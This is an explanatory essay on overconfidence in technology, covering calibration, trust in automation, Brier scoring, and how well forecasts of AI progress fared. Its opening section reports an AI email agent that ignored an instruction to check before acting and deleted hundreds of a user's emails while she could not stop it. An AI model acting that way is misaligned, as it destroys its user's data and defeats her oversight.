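# Overconfidence about technology and its correction by real-world outcomes

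## Overconfidence, trust and learning from outcomes

Overconfidence is confidence higher than the results warrant. With technology, it usually means that a person expects a machine, or their own use of it, to succeed more often than it does. Outcomes can correct this belief if the person sees them and draws the right lesson.

In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment and safety research at Meta, gave her email access to OpenClaw, an AI agent that carries out chores such as clearing an inbox or managing a calendar without step-by-step direction. She had first tried it on a small "toy" mailbox, with an instruction to check with her before acting. On her real inbox it began rapidly deleting messages. Ahmed (2026) reports in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* that she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer. It deleted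 hundreds of emails, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. Yue explained that she "got overconfident because this workflow had been working on my toy inbox for weeks".

She had tested the tool on a small mailbox for weeks, with good results. But the real inbox was much larger, and according to Ahmed, it was too large for the instruction to keep working. She could infer little from the small mailbox about how the tool would handle a large one.

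### Confidence and calibration

Confidence is the probability a person gives to a judgement being right or a system working. Calibration is how closely that probability matches the share of cases that turn out right. Suppose an engineer is 90% sure that each of a hundred software updates will install cleanly. If about ninety do, she is well calibrated. If seventy do, she is overconfident by twenty percentage points, and if ninety-eight do, she is underconfident by eight.

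Researchers have several formulas for measuring the gap between confidence and accuracy, but calibration can only be judged over many cases. A well-calibrated person who is 90% sure will still be wrong about one time in ten, so one ruined inbox doesn't by itself show that Yue was overconfident. Her account of where her confidence came from is better evidence.

### Trust and reliance

Trust is a person's belief that a system will perform as needed. Reliance is acting on the system's output. In *Trust in automation*, a review of research on how people work with automatic systems, Lee and See (2004) prefer to call trust an attitude that rests on beliefs and matters when the person faces uncertainty and has something to lose. For most purposes, trust can be treated as either a belief or an attitude, but it is distinct from reliance. An operator may trust an automatic controller and still work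 by hand because there is no time to switch it on or because setting it up takes more effort than it saves. How people use a machine is therefore at best a rough guide to what they believe about it.

Overreliance means accepting wrong outputs, and underreliance means rejecting correct ones. Lee and See, who call these "misuse" and "disuse", give an example of each. When the automated navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit.

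Wischnewski et al. (2023) define trust as calibrated when a system's perceived trustworthiness matches its actual trustworthiness. Calibrated trust is worth having, but it doesn't guarantee sensible reliance. Someone who correctly believes that a tool is right nine times in ten may still accept everything it produces, including every wrong output.

People who trust a system little and themselves a lot tend to keep manual control. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people had more confidence in their own ability than in an automatic system, even though the system was modelled on their own behaviour and performed exactly as well as they did. In such cases, overconfidence in oneself leads to too little use of a machine. Making people warier of technology will not correct this kind of overconfidence.

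### Three forms of overconfidence

Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, argue that psychologists had been using one word for three different errors.

Overestimation is thinking that one's performance is better than it is. An office worker overestimates her performance if she believes she catches nine in ten of the errors in a chatbot's drafts but catches only six. Moore and Healy also count inflated beliefs about one's level of control and chance of success as overestimation, so Yue's mistake seems to be overestimation too.

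Overplacement is ranking oneself too high against other people. The car supplies the standard example: 93% of American drivers rate themselves better than average, a figure that Collins, in *Overconfident about overconfidence*, repeats. (Strictly speaking, most drivers could beat the average if a few dreadful ones drag it down. Most of them can't beat the median.)

Overprecision is excessive certainty that one knows the truth. Suppose a project manager gives date ranges for ten software launches and says he is 90% sure of each, but only four launches fall within their ranges. He isn't necessarily an optimist, because some of the other six may have launched earlier than he predicted.

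Two of these are hard to tell apart in everyday questions about technology. Someone who picks a tool's answer as the right one and is too sure of it overrates both her performance and her certainty. Moore and Healy point out that most studies of overestimation asked about single answers and so mixed the two errors. To avoid this, they asked about a whole set of answers.

Moore and Healy had 82 people take 18 ten-question trivia quizzes, some easy, some hard, and some in between. Participants estimated their own score and that of a randomly chosen earlier player, and earned money for accurate estimates. Moore and Healy measured overplacement by subtracting a participant's actual lead over the other player from the lead she believed she had. The averages below are from estimates made after people took a quiz but before they saw the answers.

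| Quiz | Actual score | Estimated own score | Overestimation | Overplacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8.86 | 8.64 | −0.22 | +0.48 |
| Medium | 5.92 | 5.93 | +0.01 | +0.04 |
| Hard | 0.71 | 1.50 | +0.79 | −1.36 |

On hard quizzes, people overestimated their own scores but thought they had done worse than others. On easy quizzes, they underestimated their scores but thought they had done better than others. Across the 18 quizzes, the correlation between overestimation and overplacement was −0.64, which counts against treating overconfidence as a single personal trait.

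Moore and Healy explain errors in self-assessment by imperfect information, without assuming vanity. People start a quiz expecting a certain score, say five out of ten. Afterwards they have only a rough sense of how they did, so they estimate a score somewhere between that sense and their expectation. The estimate is too high after a hard quiz and too low after an easy one. They know even less about other people's scores, so they keep those estimates closer to their original expectation. As a result, they think they did worse than others on a hard quiz and better than others on an easy one. Driving fits this pattern, since beginners, who find it hard, think they are worse than average, and experienced drivers think they are better. If the pattern extends to other tools, newcomers to a difficult tool will tend to overestimate their own results while thinking that everyone else gets better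 ones.

Overprecision, by contrast, appeared at every level of difficulty. Participants assigned probabilities to all eleven possible scores, and Moore and Healy used these to work out the range each person was about 90% sure of. Average confidence in these ranges was 90.5%, but they contained the true score only 73.1% of the time, and only 55.1% of the time before people had seen the quiz. Their theory explains little of this. A later paper, *A Behavioral Demonstration of Overconfidence in Judgment*, calls overprecision the most durable and least understood form of overconfidence.

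Participants saw their own score, the other player's score and their earnings after every round, but over 18 rounds they did not get better at estimating their own scores. Moore and Healy had predicted this, reasoning that if the errors come from a reasonable weighing of poor information, there is little for experience to improve. There may also be a simpler reason. Topic and difficulty changed from round to round in a random order, so even prompt, accurate feedback on a sports quiz was little help in estimating a score on the next quiz, about geography.

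### The learning loop

For an outcome to correct someone's confidence, five things have to happen in order.

1. A person makes a judgement, for example that an agent will ask before it deletes anything. The link breaks if the judgement is so vague that no result could contradict it.
2. The judgement leads to an action, such as handing over the inbox. The link breaks if something else decides the action, for instance a rule that everyone must use the tool.
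3. An outcome occurs. The link breaks if the same outcome would have come whatever the person did.
4. The person observes the outcome and attributes it to a cause. The link breaks if the outcome stays out of sight or the person settles on the wrong cause.
5. Confidence changes. The link breaks if the person sees the result, explains it correctly and carries on believing what they believed before.

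The idea of a learning cycle whose links can break goes back to work on organisations. Schulz's 2001 summary of March and Olsen (1975) lists four breaks. Rigid job rules can stop people from acting on what they have learned. A staff unit can find a better method that the organisation never adopts. An organisation can learn from a response it did not cause. The fourth break occurs when it is unclear what happened or why. The Systems Thinker's *Managing Organizational Learning Cycles* adds a break within the individual, "situational learning", in which someone solves each crisis as it comes and carries nothing over to the next.

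Learning from outcomes is especially hard in good times. Levitt and March (1988), in *Organizational Learning*, note that when conditions are very favourable, only an exceptionally poor routine will lead to failure, so whatever the organisation is doing looks like the reason for its success. They call this superstitious learning, and say that technicians getting to know a new technology are prone to it. A company that adopts an AI tool in a boom year will probably do well whether or not the tool helps, so it will learn very little about the tool from that year's results.

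Partisanship also distorts how people explain outcomes. Leaders tend to credit successes to their own actions and blame failures on other people or outside forces, and their opponents tend to do the reverse. Levitt and March add that advocates of a policy often take its failure as a sign that nobody pursued it vigorously enough. The same argument could arise over new software. After a botched project, its champion might call for more training and wider use while its critics call for its removal, with both sides citing the project as evidence. One outcome can therefore leave a workplace more divided, with some people overconfident about the tool and others underconfident.

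The Association for Psychological Science's *People Are Overly Confident in Their Own Knowledge, Despite Errors* reports that Albert Mannes and Don Moore found that the more confident people were in their estimates of an uncertain quantity, the less they adjusted them in response to feedback about their accuracy. The task was numerical guessing and did not involve machines. But if the same holds for machines, the people who are surest of them will correct their views the least, and they may well be the people who most need to.

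Lee and See describe trust and reliance as a closed loop in which each affects the other. People don't use a system they distrust, so they see little of what it can do and their trust has no chance to grow. They monitor a system less when they trust it highly, so their trust can keep growing even while occasional faults occur. Two operators who start with only slightly different levels of trust may end up with one using the automation for everything and the other working entirely by hand, each with experience that seems to support the choice.

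### A simple learning rule

The simplest way to put the last link into numbers is this rule:

new belief = old belief + rate × (outcome − old belief)

The belief is a probability that the system will work. The outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The rate, between 0 and 1, sets how far each outcome moves the belief.

With a learning rate of 0.2 and a starting belief of 0.90, one failure lowers the belief by 0.2 × 0.90 = 0.18, to 0.72. If a success follows, the belief rises by 0.2 × 0.28 = 0.056, to 0.776. It takes five successes in a row after the failure to get back above 0.90. The failure has a larger effect because it is further from a belief of 0.90 than a success is, and so more surprising, not because the calculation assumes any special dread of failure. For a person who starts at 0.10, a success changes the belief more than a failure does.

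The rule gives older results less weight. A failure has a weight of 0.2 when it happens, 0.16 after one more case and 0.128 after two. Real operators seem to respond to faults in a similar way. Lee and See report that an equation of this general type, in which a fault has its largest effect immediately and a shrinking effect afterwards, accounted for between 60% and 86% of the variance in operators' reliance on automation. This supports the general shape of the rule but doesn't show that people compute anything like it. Fuller models of how people learn about an AI system use two parameters instead of a single rate.

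Choosing the rate involves a trade-off. If a system works 90% of the time and never changes, a belief that follows the rule at a rate of 0.2 still ends up fluctuating around 0.90, with a standard deviation of 0.10. A rate of 0.05 cuts the fluctuation by about half but makes the person slow to notice when the system gets worse. Simulations by Levinthal and March, which Schulz also describes, found the same trade-off in model organisations, where fast learners responded to false signals as quickly as to true ones.

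The rule makes two assumptions: that the person sees the outcome, and that the outcome bears on the next case.

Yue's test failed on the second. If someone starts undecided, at 0.50, and watches an agent handle a toy inbox correctly twenty times, her belief rises to 0.994 at a rate of 0.2. The rule has no term for the size of the inbox, so it applies the same 0.994 to a mailbox where the agent has no track record.

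The *Royal Majesty* was off course for 24 hours, and the crew did not act on it. An officer might have begun that day with 0.90 confidence in the navigation system and counted every quiet hour as a success. If each success closed about a fifth of the remaining gap to full confidence, the officer would have ended the day at 0.9995, shortly before the ship ran aground.

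## Scoring predictions about technology against what happened

Most people never put a number on how much they trust a tool, so when it fails they can't say how surprised they should be. Writing down a number before the outcome is known lets them compare it with the results.

### Writing the prediction down

A prediction can be scored properly only if it has a claim, a probability, a deadline and a resolution rule, which states in advance what evidence will settle the claim. "The new chatbot will save us a lot of work" is only a claim. A support manager could score this version: "There is a 70% chance that by 31 March the chatbot will have closed 200 tickets that no customer reopened within a week, according to the ticket log."

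The hardest part of a prediction to write is usually the resolution rule, which determines whether it came true. Elon Musk predicted that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year". *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of forecasts with verdicts, marks this as mostly false but notes that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to judge. The collection also includes Aidan McLau's forecast, which gave a 0.6 probability that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a handful of famous open questions in mathematics, during 2025. This was easier to judge, because none of the models solved one.

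When a concept is too loose to measure, forecasters can agree on who will judge whether it has been achieved. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute reports asking its standing panel how likely it was that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The institute told panelists to count as AGI a commercial system that beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost.

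Specific predictions are riskier for the person who makes them. Eli Lifland co-wrote *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how AI might develop from 2025 through 2027. In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), he says that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that detailed hypotheses are valuable even when any particular one is unlikely. *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, a call for new predictions from his organisation, the AI Futures Project, reports that the organisation's members found it useful to register their 2025 forecasts in advance and check them a year later.

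Once the deadline passes, the forecaster puts all the predictions made at the same confidence into one group and counts how many came true.

### A worked example

Suppose an accountant asks an AI system 100 questions about tax rules. After reading each answer, and before looking up the rule, she writes down the probability that the answer is right, choosing from only three probabilities.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
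|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 50 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| 0.80 | 30 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 0.60 | 20 | 11 | 0.55 | 0.05 |

Her overconfidence score is her mean confidence minus the share of answers that were right:

mean confidence = (50 × 0.95 + 30 × 0.80 + 20 × 0.60) / 100 = 0.835

overconfidence = 0.835 − 0.72 = 0.115

In this score, errors in opposite directions cancel out. Someone who is 20 points too confident about half the answers and 20 points too doubtful about the rest gets a perfect zero. Expected calibration error avoids this by ignoring the direction of each gap. It multiplies the size of each group's gap by the group's share of the answers and adds up the results:

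expected calibration error = 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.115

The two scores match here because the accountant was too confident in every group. The person whose errors cancelled out would have an expected calibration error of 0.20.

Neither score measures discrimination. If the accountant had written 0.72 beside every answer, she would have scored zero on both, even though her numbers wouldn't have shown which answers to check. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, measures both calibration and discrimination. It is the average of (probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and someone who always says 0.5 gets 0.25.

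An answer the accountant rated at 0.95 adds 0.0025 to her total if it is right and 0.9025 if it is wrong. Her top group therefore adds 40 × 0.0025 + 10 × 0.9025 = 9.125. The other two groups add 6.6 and 5.0. The total is 20.725, and dividing by 100 gives a Brier score of 0.20725.

People can't improve their expected Brier score by stating a probability they don't believe. If someone believes the chance is p but states q, their expected penalty is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), which is smallest when q equals p.

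When every prediction in a group has the same stated confidence, the Brier score splits exactly into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

- Reliability is the average squared gap between confidence and the share right: 0.5 × 0.15² + 0.3 × 0.10² + 0.2 × 0.05² = 0.01475. Despite the name, a low number is good.
- Resolution is the average squared distance between each group's share right and the overall share, 0.72. Here it is 0.5 × 0.08² + 0.3 × 0.02² + 0.2 × 0.17² = 0.0091. It measures discrimination (and has nothing to do with the resolution rule), so a high number is good.
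- Uncertainty is 0.72 × 0.28 = 0.2016. It depends only on how often the AI was right, so nothing the accountant writes down can change it.

If the accountant had written 0.72 every time, her Brier score would have been 0.2016, slightly better than the one she got. She had some idea of which answers were good, but her overconfidence worsened her score more than that knowledge improved it. If she had said 0.80, 0.70 and 0.55 instead of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.60, she would have scored 0.1925.

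The uncertainty term also makes it unfair to compare Brier scores across tasks. If an AI system is right 95% of the time, uncertainty is only 0.0475, so even someone who can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones can get a score that looks very good.

### How many cases are enough

Luck could explain some of the accountant's gaps. If she was perfectly calibrated and her errors were independent, she would get nine or more wrong out of 20 in the 0.60 group about two times in five, and nine or more wrong out of 30 in the 0.80 group about one time in eight. Only the 0.95 group is strong evidence of overconfidence by itself, because the chance of ten or more wrong out of 50 is about 1 in 6,000.

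Expected calibration error needs particular care because chance gaps in either direction increase it. A perfectly calibrated person with the same 50, 30 and 20 answers would still score about 0.05 on average. Splitting the answers into more groups raises this average because each group has fewer cases.

The overall overconfidence score is steadier. For a calibrated person, it would vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.035, so the accountant's 0.115 is more than three standard deviations from zero. With only ten answers in the same proportions, the standard deviation would be 0.11, and a score of 0.115 would be very weak evidence of overconfidence.

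These figures are too generous if the errors share a cause. If the AI got ten answers wrong because it misread one tax rule, the accountant has seen something closer to one failure than ten.

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs a contest between professional human forecasters and AI bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that in the latest contest, ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.935). If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 94% of the time. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by about 20 points, which was statistically significant.

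### Hard questions, easy questions and noise

The accountant's score also depends on which questions she asks. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people tend to be overconfident on hard sets of questions and less so, or even underconfident, on easy ones, a pattern called the hard–easy effect. Moore and Healy's quiz-takers showed it when they estimated their scores. A company that tests its staff on questions chosen to make a chatbot fail will probably find them overconfident about the chatbot, while the same staff may look underconfident on easy questions.

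Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, argued that much of the overconfidence that earlier studies had found came from the way researchers chose questions. In their own experiment, people judged which of two German cities was larger. Someone might reason that a city with a top football club is probably the larger one. If that rule works for nine pairs in ten, 90% confidence is sensible. But a quiz-setter who likes surprising questions will choose the pairs where it fails. When Gigerenzer and his colleagues drew the cities at random, overconfidence practically vanished, though the same people were overconfident by about 14 percentage points on a conventional set of general-knowledge questions.

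Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994), in *Simultaneous Over- and Underconfidence*, attributed apparent overconfidence to random error. Suppose every AI answer has a 0.75 chance of being right and the accountant senses this correctly on average, but her mood makes her write 0.85 half the time and 0.65 the other half. In both groups, 75% of the answers will be right. She will look overconfident by ten points in the 0.85 group and underconfident by ten in the 0.65 group, though she has no bias. Erev and his colleagues showed that the same judgements can look overconfident when researchers group them by stated confidence and underconfident when they group them by how often the event occurs.

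Both arguments are right about the danger, but neither explains all overconfidence. Griffin and Tversky (1992), in *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence*, also drew their questions at random, using pairs of American states. People asked which state had the higher school graduation rate were right about half the time but roughly two-thirds confident. Klayman, Soll and colleagues (1999), in *Overconfidence*, used methods that separate real bias from the statistical effects of noise, and still found overconfidence overall. It was slight when people chose between two answers and large when they gave ranges. It varied with the subject of the questions but not with their difficulty.

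In the accountant's table, the gap grows from 0.05 to 0.15 as her confidence rises, and noise could explain some of that increase. Noise can't easily explain the overall gap of 0.115, because noise that raises her numbers as often as it lowers them doesn't change their average. A biased choice of questions could explain the overall gap, and she can guard against that by drawing the questions at random from her ordinary work.

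### Forecasts of AI progress

Enough time has passed for researchers to score many forecasts about AI, and some overestimated progress while others underestimated it.

In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts from 169 people. Some were experts in fields such as AI or climate, and others were "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier tournaments on world events. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had an answer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group assigned to what happened on four AI questions. Three concern benchmarks, standard tests for comparing AI models.

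| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Scored as a single yes-or-no claim, a 2.3% forecast for something that happened gets a Brier score of 0.95, where 1 is the worst possible. The four misses are probably not independent evidence, because general improvements in language models led to all of them.

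Forecasters in the same tournament made the opposite error about green technology, expecting more progress than occurred. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. The experts had expected more progress than the superforecasters on both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

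Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that many questions concerned rare events that did not occur or quantities that move slowly, which suits such rules. Even so, a forecaster's score should be compared with that of a trend line. The median of the whole group's forecasts was more accurate than individual forecasts by about one standard deviation, but it did not clearly beat the trend line either.

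Later expert forecasts of AI were again too low, at least on coding. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports on a survey from late 2025. The median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of the hard problems on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. By the time the institute published the results, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had reached 33%. However, according to a reader's comment below the post, the set had only 15 problems and GPT-5.2 solved five, so one problem more or less would change the score by almost seven points.

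In spring 2026 the institute asked experts and superforecasters about time horizons, a measure from the AI evaluation group METR. A model's time horizon is the length of software task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. At 80% success, the best model then had a horizon of 1.5 hours. The median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos to its chart, with a horizon of 3.1 hours. That was already close to both forecasts, with more than seven months of the year left.

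### When people who expect rapid progress make the forecasts

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores forecasts from a different group, 421 survey respondents, most of whom were fairly new to the AI field. Half of the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Some also gave ranges that they were 80% sure would contain the result.

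| Question, for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result | 80% ranges containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; human expert baseline = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
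| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16bn | $30.4bn | 57.7% |
| Americans who name technology as the top national problem | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

(Epoch AI raised the OSWorld result from 66.3% after publication, so the share of ranges beside it may rest on the older figure.)

These forecasters were close on several benchmarks, overestimated one and clearly underestimated another. Their errors beyond the benchmarks were large: revenue was almost double what they expected, and public concern was less than a third of what they expected. People who believe AI is moving fast can still forecast too high or too low on a particular question.

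The survey respondents' ranges were fairly well calibrated. Across all seven questions, about 77% of the ranges contained the result, against a claimed 80%, which is a much smaller shortfall than Moore and Healy's quiz-takers had. But the survey had only seven outcomes. Unexpectedly high revenue meant that everyone who had guessed low was wrong together, so the 906 ranges amount to far fewer than 906 independent tests.

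In one case, forecasters adjusted slightly too far after a single result. In late 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored around 25% on FrontierMath, where the previous best was 2%. According to Epoch AI, the median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result before the announcement and about 10% above it afterwards.

### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027* came out in April 2025, with Daniel Kokotajlo as lead author. It is a story with numbers in it rather than a set of probabilities, so readers can't plot its calibration. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) measures how fast progress has been relative to the story. A multiplier of 1 means progress is on schedule, and 0.5 means it is half as fast.

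Early in 2026, overall progress was estimated at about 0.65 times the pace predicted in *AI 2027*. The scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best model reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than predicted.

The overall score depended heavily on how the graders combined the numbers. They averaged by category because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power and would otherwise have dominated. Averaging the individual predictions would have given 0.75, and their median was 0.84. The time-horizon result also depended on which curve was used. Progress was at 0.66 times the pace predicted by the group's originally published curve, which contained an error, and 1.04 times the pace predicted by a corrected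 curve.

The group judged most of the scenario's descriptive passages to be on track, but these judgments are harder to trust as evidence because the group was grading its own work and some passages had no rule for deciding whether they had come true. For example, *AI 2027* said that companies would "frequently" update their models, and a reader who had taken this to mean every day or week gave the prediction a B or B-minus. Another commenter observed that benchmark and revenue forecasts are graded strictly, while a claim that a model is "aligned" (pursues the goals its developers intended) can't be graded that way until something goes wrong.

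Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, repeated the exercise in August and put the pace at roughly 70% to 90%. The rise reflects both faster progress and a different set of questions, because the AI Futures Project had dropped some old predictions from the count, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores that had gone badly. The regrading also recorded new misses. The scenario had predicted that China would merge its AI companies' work into a national project by mid-2026, which did not happen. The biggest numerical error was on a survey measure of public attention to AI. The group wondered whether it should have chosen a better measure, since AI does seem more prominent than a year earlier. That is a sensible consideration for the next forecast, but this prediction still counts as a miss.

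### What the forecasters changed

A poor score is more useful if the forecaster can find the part of the reasoning that failed. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra's *Biological Anchors* report estimated when AI developers would have enough computing power for AGI, and its forecast centred on the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors* judges that date about twenty years too late. In a passage that a commenter on *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* quotes, the retrospective finds that Cotra came close on spending and on the price of computing. Her main error was to assume that algorithms would improve by 30% a year when the real figure was about 200%. She had said that this was the input she was least sure of. (Cotra also came third of the 421 people in the 2025 survey, so someone can be very good at forecasting the next year and still be decades out on a longer question.)

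In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to rate, on a ten-point scale, how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, repeating a question from nine months earlier. Experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one point of their first answer.

The *AI 2027* forecasters moved their dates much further. They pushed them back during 2025, then *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) brought them forward again. Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder", an AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. This was partly because METR's time horizons were growing faster than the group had assumed. Kokotajlo also cut the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to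 one, a judgement based on how much Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him rather than on a scored prediction.

The largest revision came in November 2026, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the increase. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given a speed-up that large less than a 4% chance. They all now expected an AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown. They looked for what was wrong with their model but reached no firm conclusion.

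When something happens that a model gave less than a 4% chance, that is a good reason to doubt the model. But METR's figure is an estimate, and METR said it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, so the forecasters made large revisions based on one uncertain estimate. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi says he thinks they should have made many of these changes months earlier, based on what Anthropic and OpenAI were already reporting. He also worries that some people are now overreacting, and he puts the chance of such an AI in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

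Observers of the same period still disagree about whether forecasters more often expected too much progress or too little. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had expected far too little, AI experts somewhat too little, and the heads of AI companies slightly too much. He says he also expected too little. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used records of how OpenAI and Google staff work with AI internally. He found that the length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems completed with 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* or METR's trend implied.

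Some of this disagreement comes from what each side measured. Benchmarks mostly use tidy tasks that a computer can mark, and real research is messier. The companies also differ. METR's November estimate concerned Anthropic, which Naam largely left out of his analysis because it had not released data as detailed as OpenAI's. A manager who wants to know whether an AI agent can take over a month of untidy office work should write her resolution rule about that work, since a forecast of benchmark scores could be exactly right and still mislead her.

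## Choosing feedback that corrects overconfidence

People who forecast AI progress may wait a year to score a handful of predictions. A weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain tomorrow finds out within a day whether it rained, then makes another forecast of the same kind. Such quick, repeated feedback helps weather forecasters learn much more easily how far to trust their own judgement.

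### When experience teaches

Weather forecasters are the usual example of people whose confidence matches their results. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) cites meteorologists whose next-day rain forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.13. In 1987, Gideon Keren asked bridge players how likely they were to make their contract, that is, to win the number of tricks they had promised. The experts were extremely well calibrated and the less experienced players were overconfident, according to *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect* (Sieck and Arkes, 2005). Keren attributed the difference to the experts' far greater practice at a game that regularly shows players how their judgements turned out.

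Physicians did much worse in a 1981 study by Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead. The physicians examined about 1,500 patients with coughs and estimated each one's chance of having pneumonia, which chest X-rays then confirmed or ruled out. Of the patients they gave a chance close to 90%, fewer than one in five had pneumonia. Caution may explain some of this, since missing a case of pneumonia is worse than ordering an unnecessary X-ray, though a cautious physician can order an X-ray at a 20% chance without believing that the chance is 90%.

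The psychologist Robin Hogarth, in *Educating Intuition* (2001), distinguishes "kind" from "wicked" learning environments. Feedback in a kind environment is accurate, plentiful, and drawn from situations like the ones people will judge later, while in a wicked one it is missing or misleading. Hogarth's example of a wicked environment is a physician in New York in the early 20th century who predicted typhoid by feeling patients' tongues. He didn't wash his hands between patients, so he infected them and his predictions kept coming true.

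Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition, while Klein had studied experts, such as firefighters, whose intuition served them well. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that intuition is trustworthy only when the environment is regular enough for the available cues to predict what will happen, and when the person has had long practice with quick, clear feedback. An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether these conditions hold.

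Someone who uses an AI system can ask the same questions about her own work. A programmer may see within seconds whether AI-written code passes its tests, and may do so dozens of times a day. A manager who uses an AI system to shortlist job applicants waits months to see how the recruits perform, can't be sure why they performed that way, and never finds out how the people she rejected would have done. Even prompt, clear and repeated outcomes can mislead if they come from situations unlike those in which the system will be used. Summer Yue had weeks of good results, but they came from a toy inbox and weren't a reliable guide to how the system would handle her real one.

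### What outcomes can do on their own

Outcome feedback seems to work better when the questions resemble one another. Niu and Harvey (2022), in *Outcome feedback reduces over-forecasting of inflation and overconfidence in forecasts*, review experiments in which people answered a question, stated their confidence and then found out whether they were right. In Winman and Juslin's experiment, people judged which of two causes of death was more common among Swedes. They began overconfident, and only those who got feedback lost the bias, which disappeared by the fourth block of questions. Feedback generally made no difference when the questions covered unrelated general knowledge. Similarly, Moore and Healy's quiz-takers didn't get better at estimating their scores over 18 rounds on changing topics.

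Niu and Harvey then ran two experiments. In the first, they analysed forecasts from 87 people. For each of 20 unnamed countries, participants saw ten years of inflation figures, forecast the next year's rate, and gave the probability that their forecast was within 20% of the true figure. One of two groups saw the true rate after each of the first ten forecasts, and neither group saw any outcomes during the last ten.

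Without feedback, overconfidence rose from 0.29 in the first half to 0.38 in the second, while with feedback it stayed at 0.24. So feedback worked mainly by stopping people from becoming more confident as they practised. People who received feedback were still badly overconfident. They gave their forecasts nearly a 50% chance of being close enough, but only about a quarter were.

The difference between the groups persisted after the feedback stopped, which suggests that people had learned something and weren't just trying harder while they expected to see results. In the second experiment, which analyzed 388 people, those who received feedback after every fifth forecast benefited as much as those who received it every time. People may need to discover only once or twice that they are too sure. That would help anyone with little time to check a tool, although a few outcomes can't establish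 how often the tool is right.

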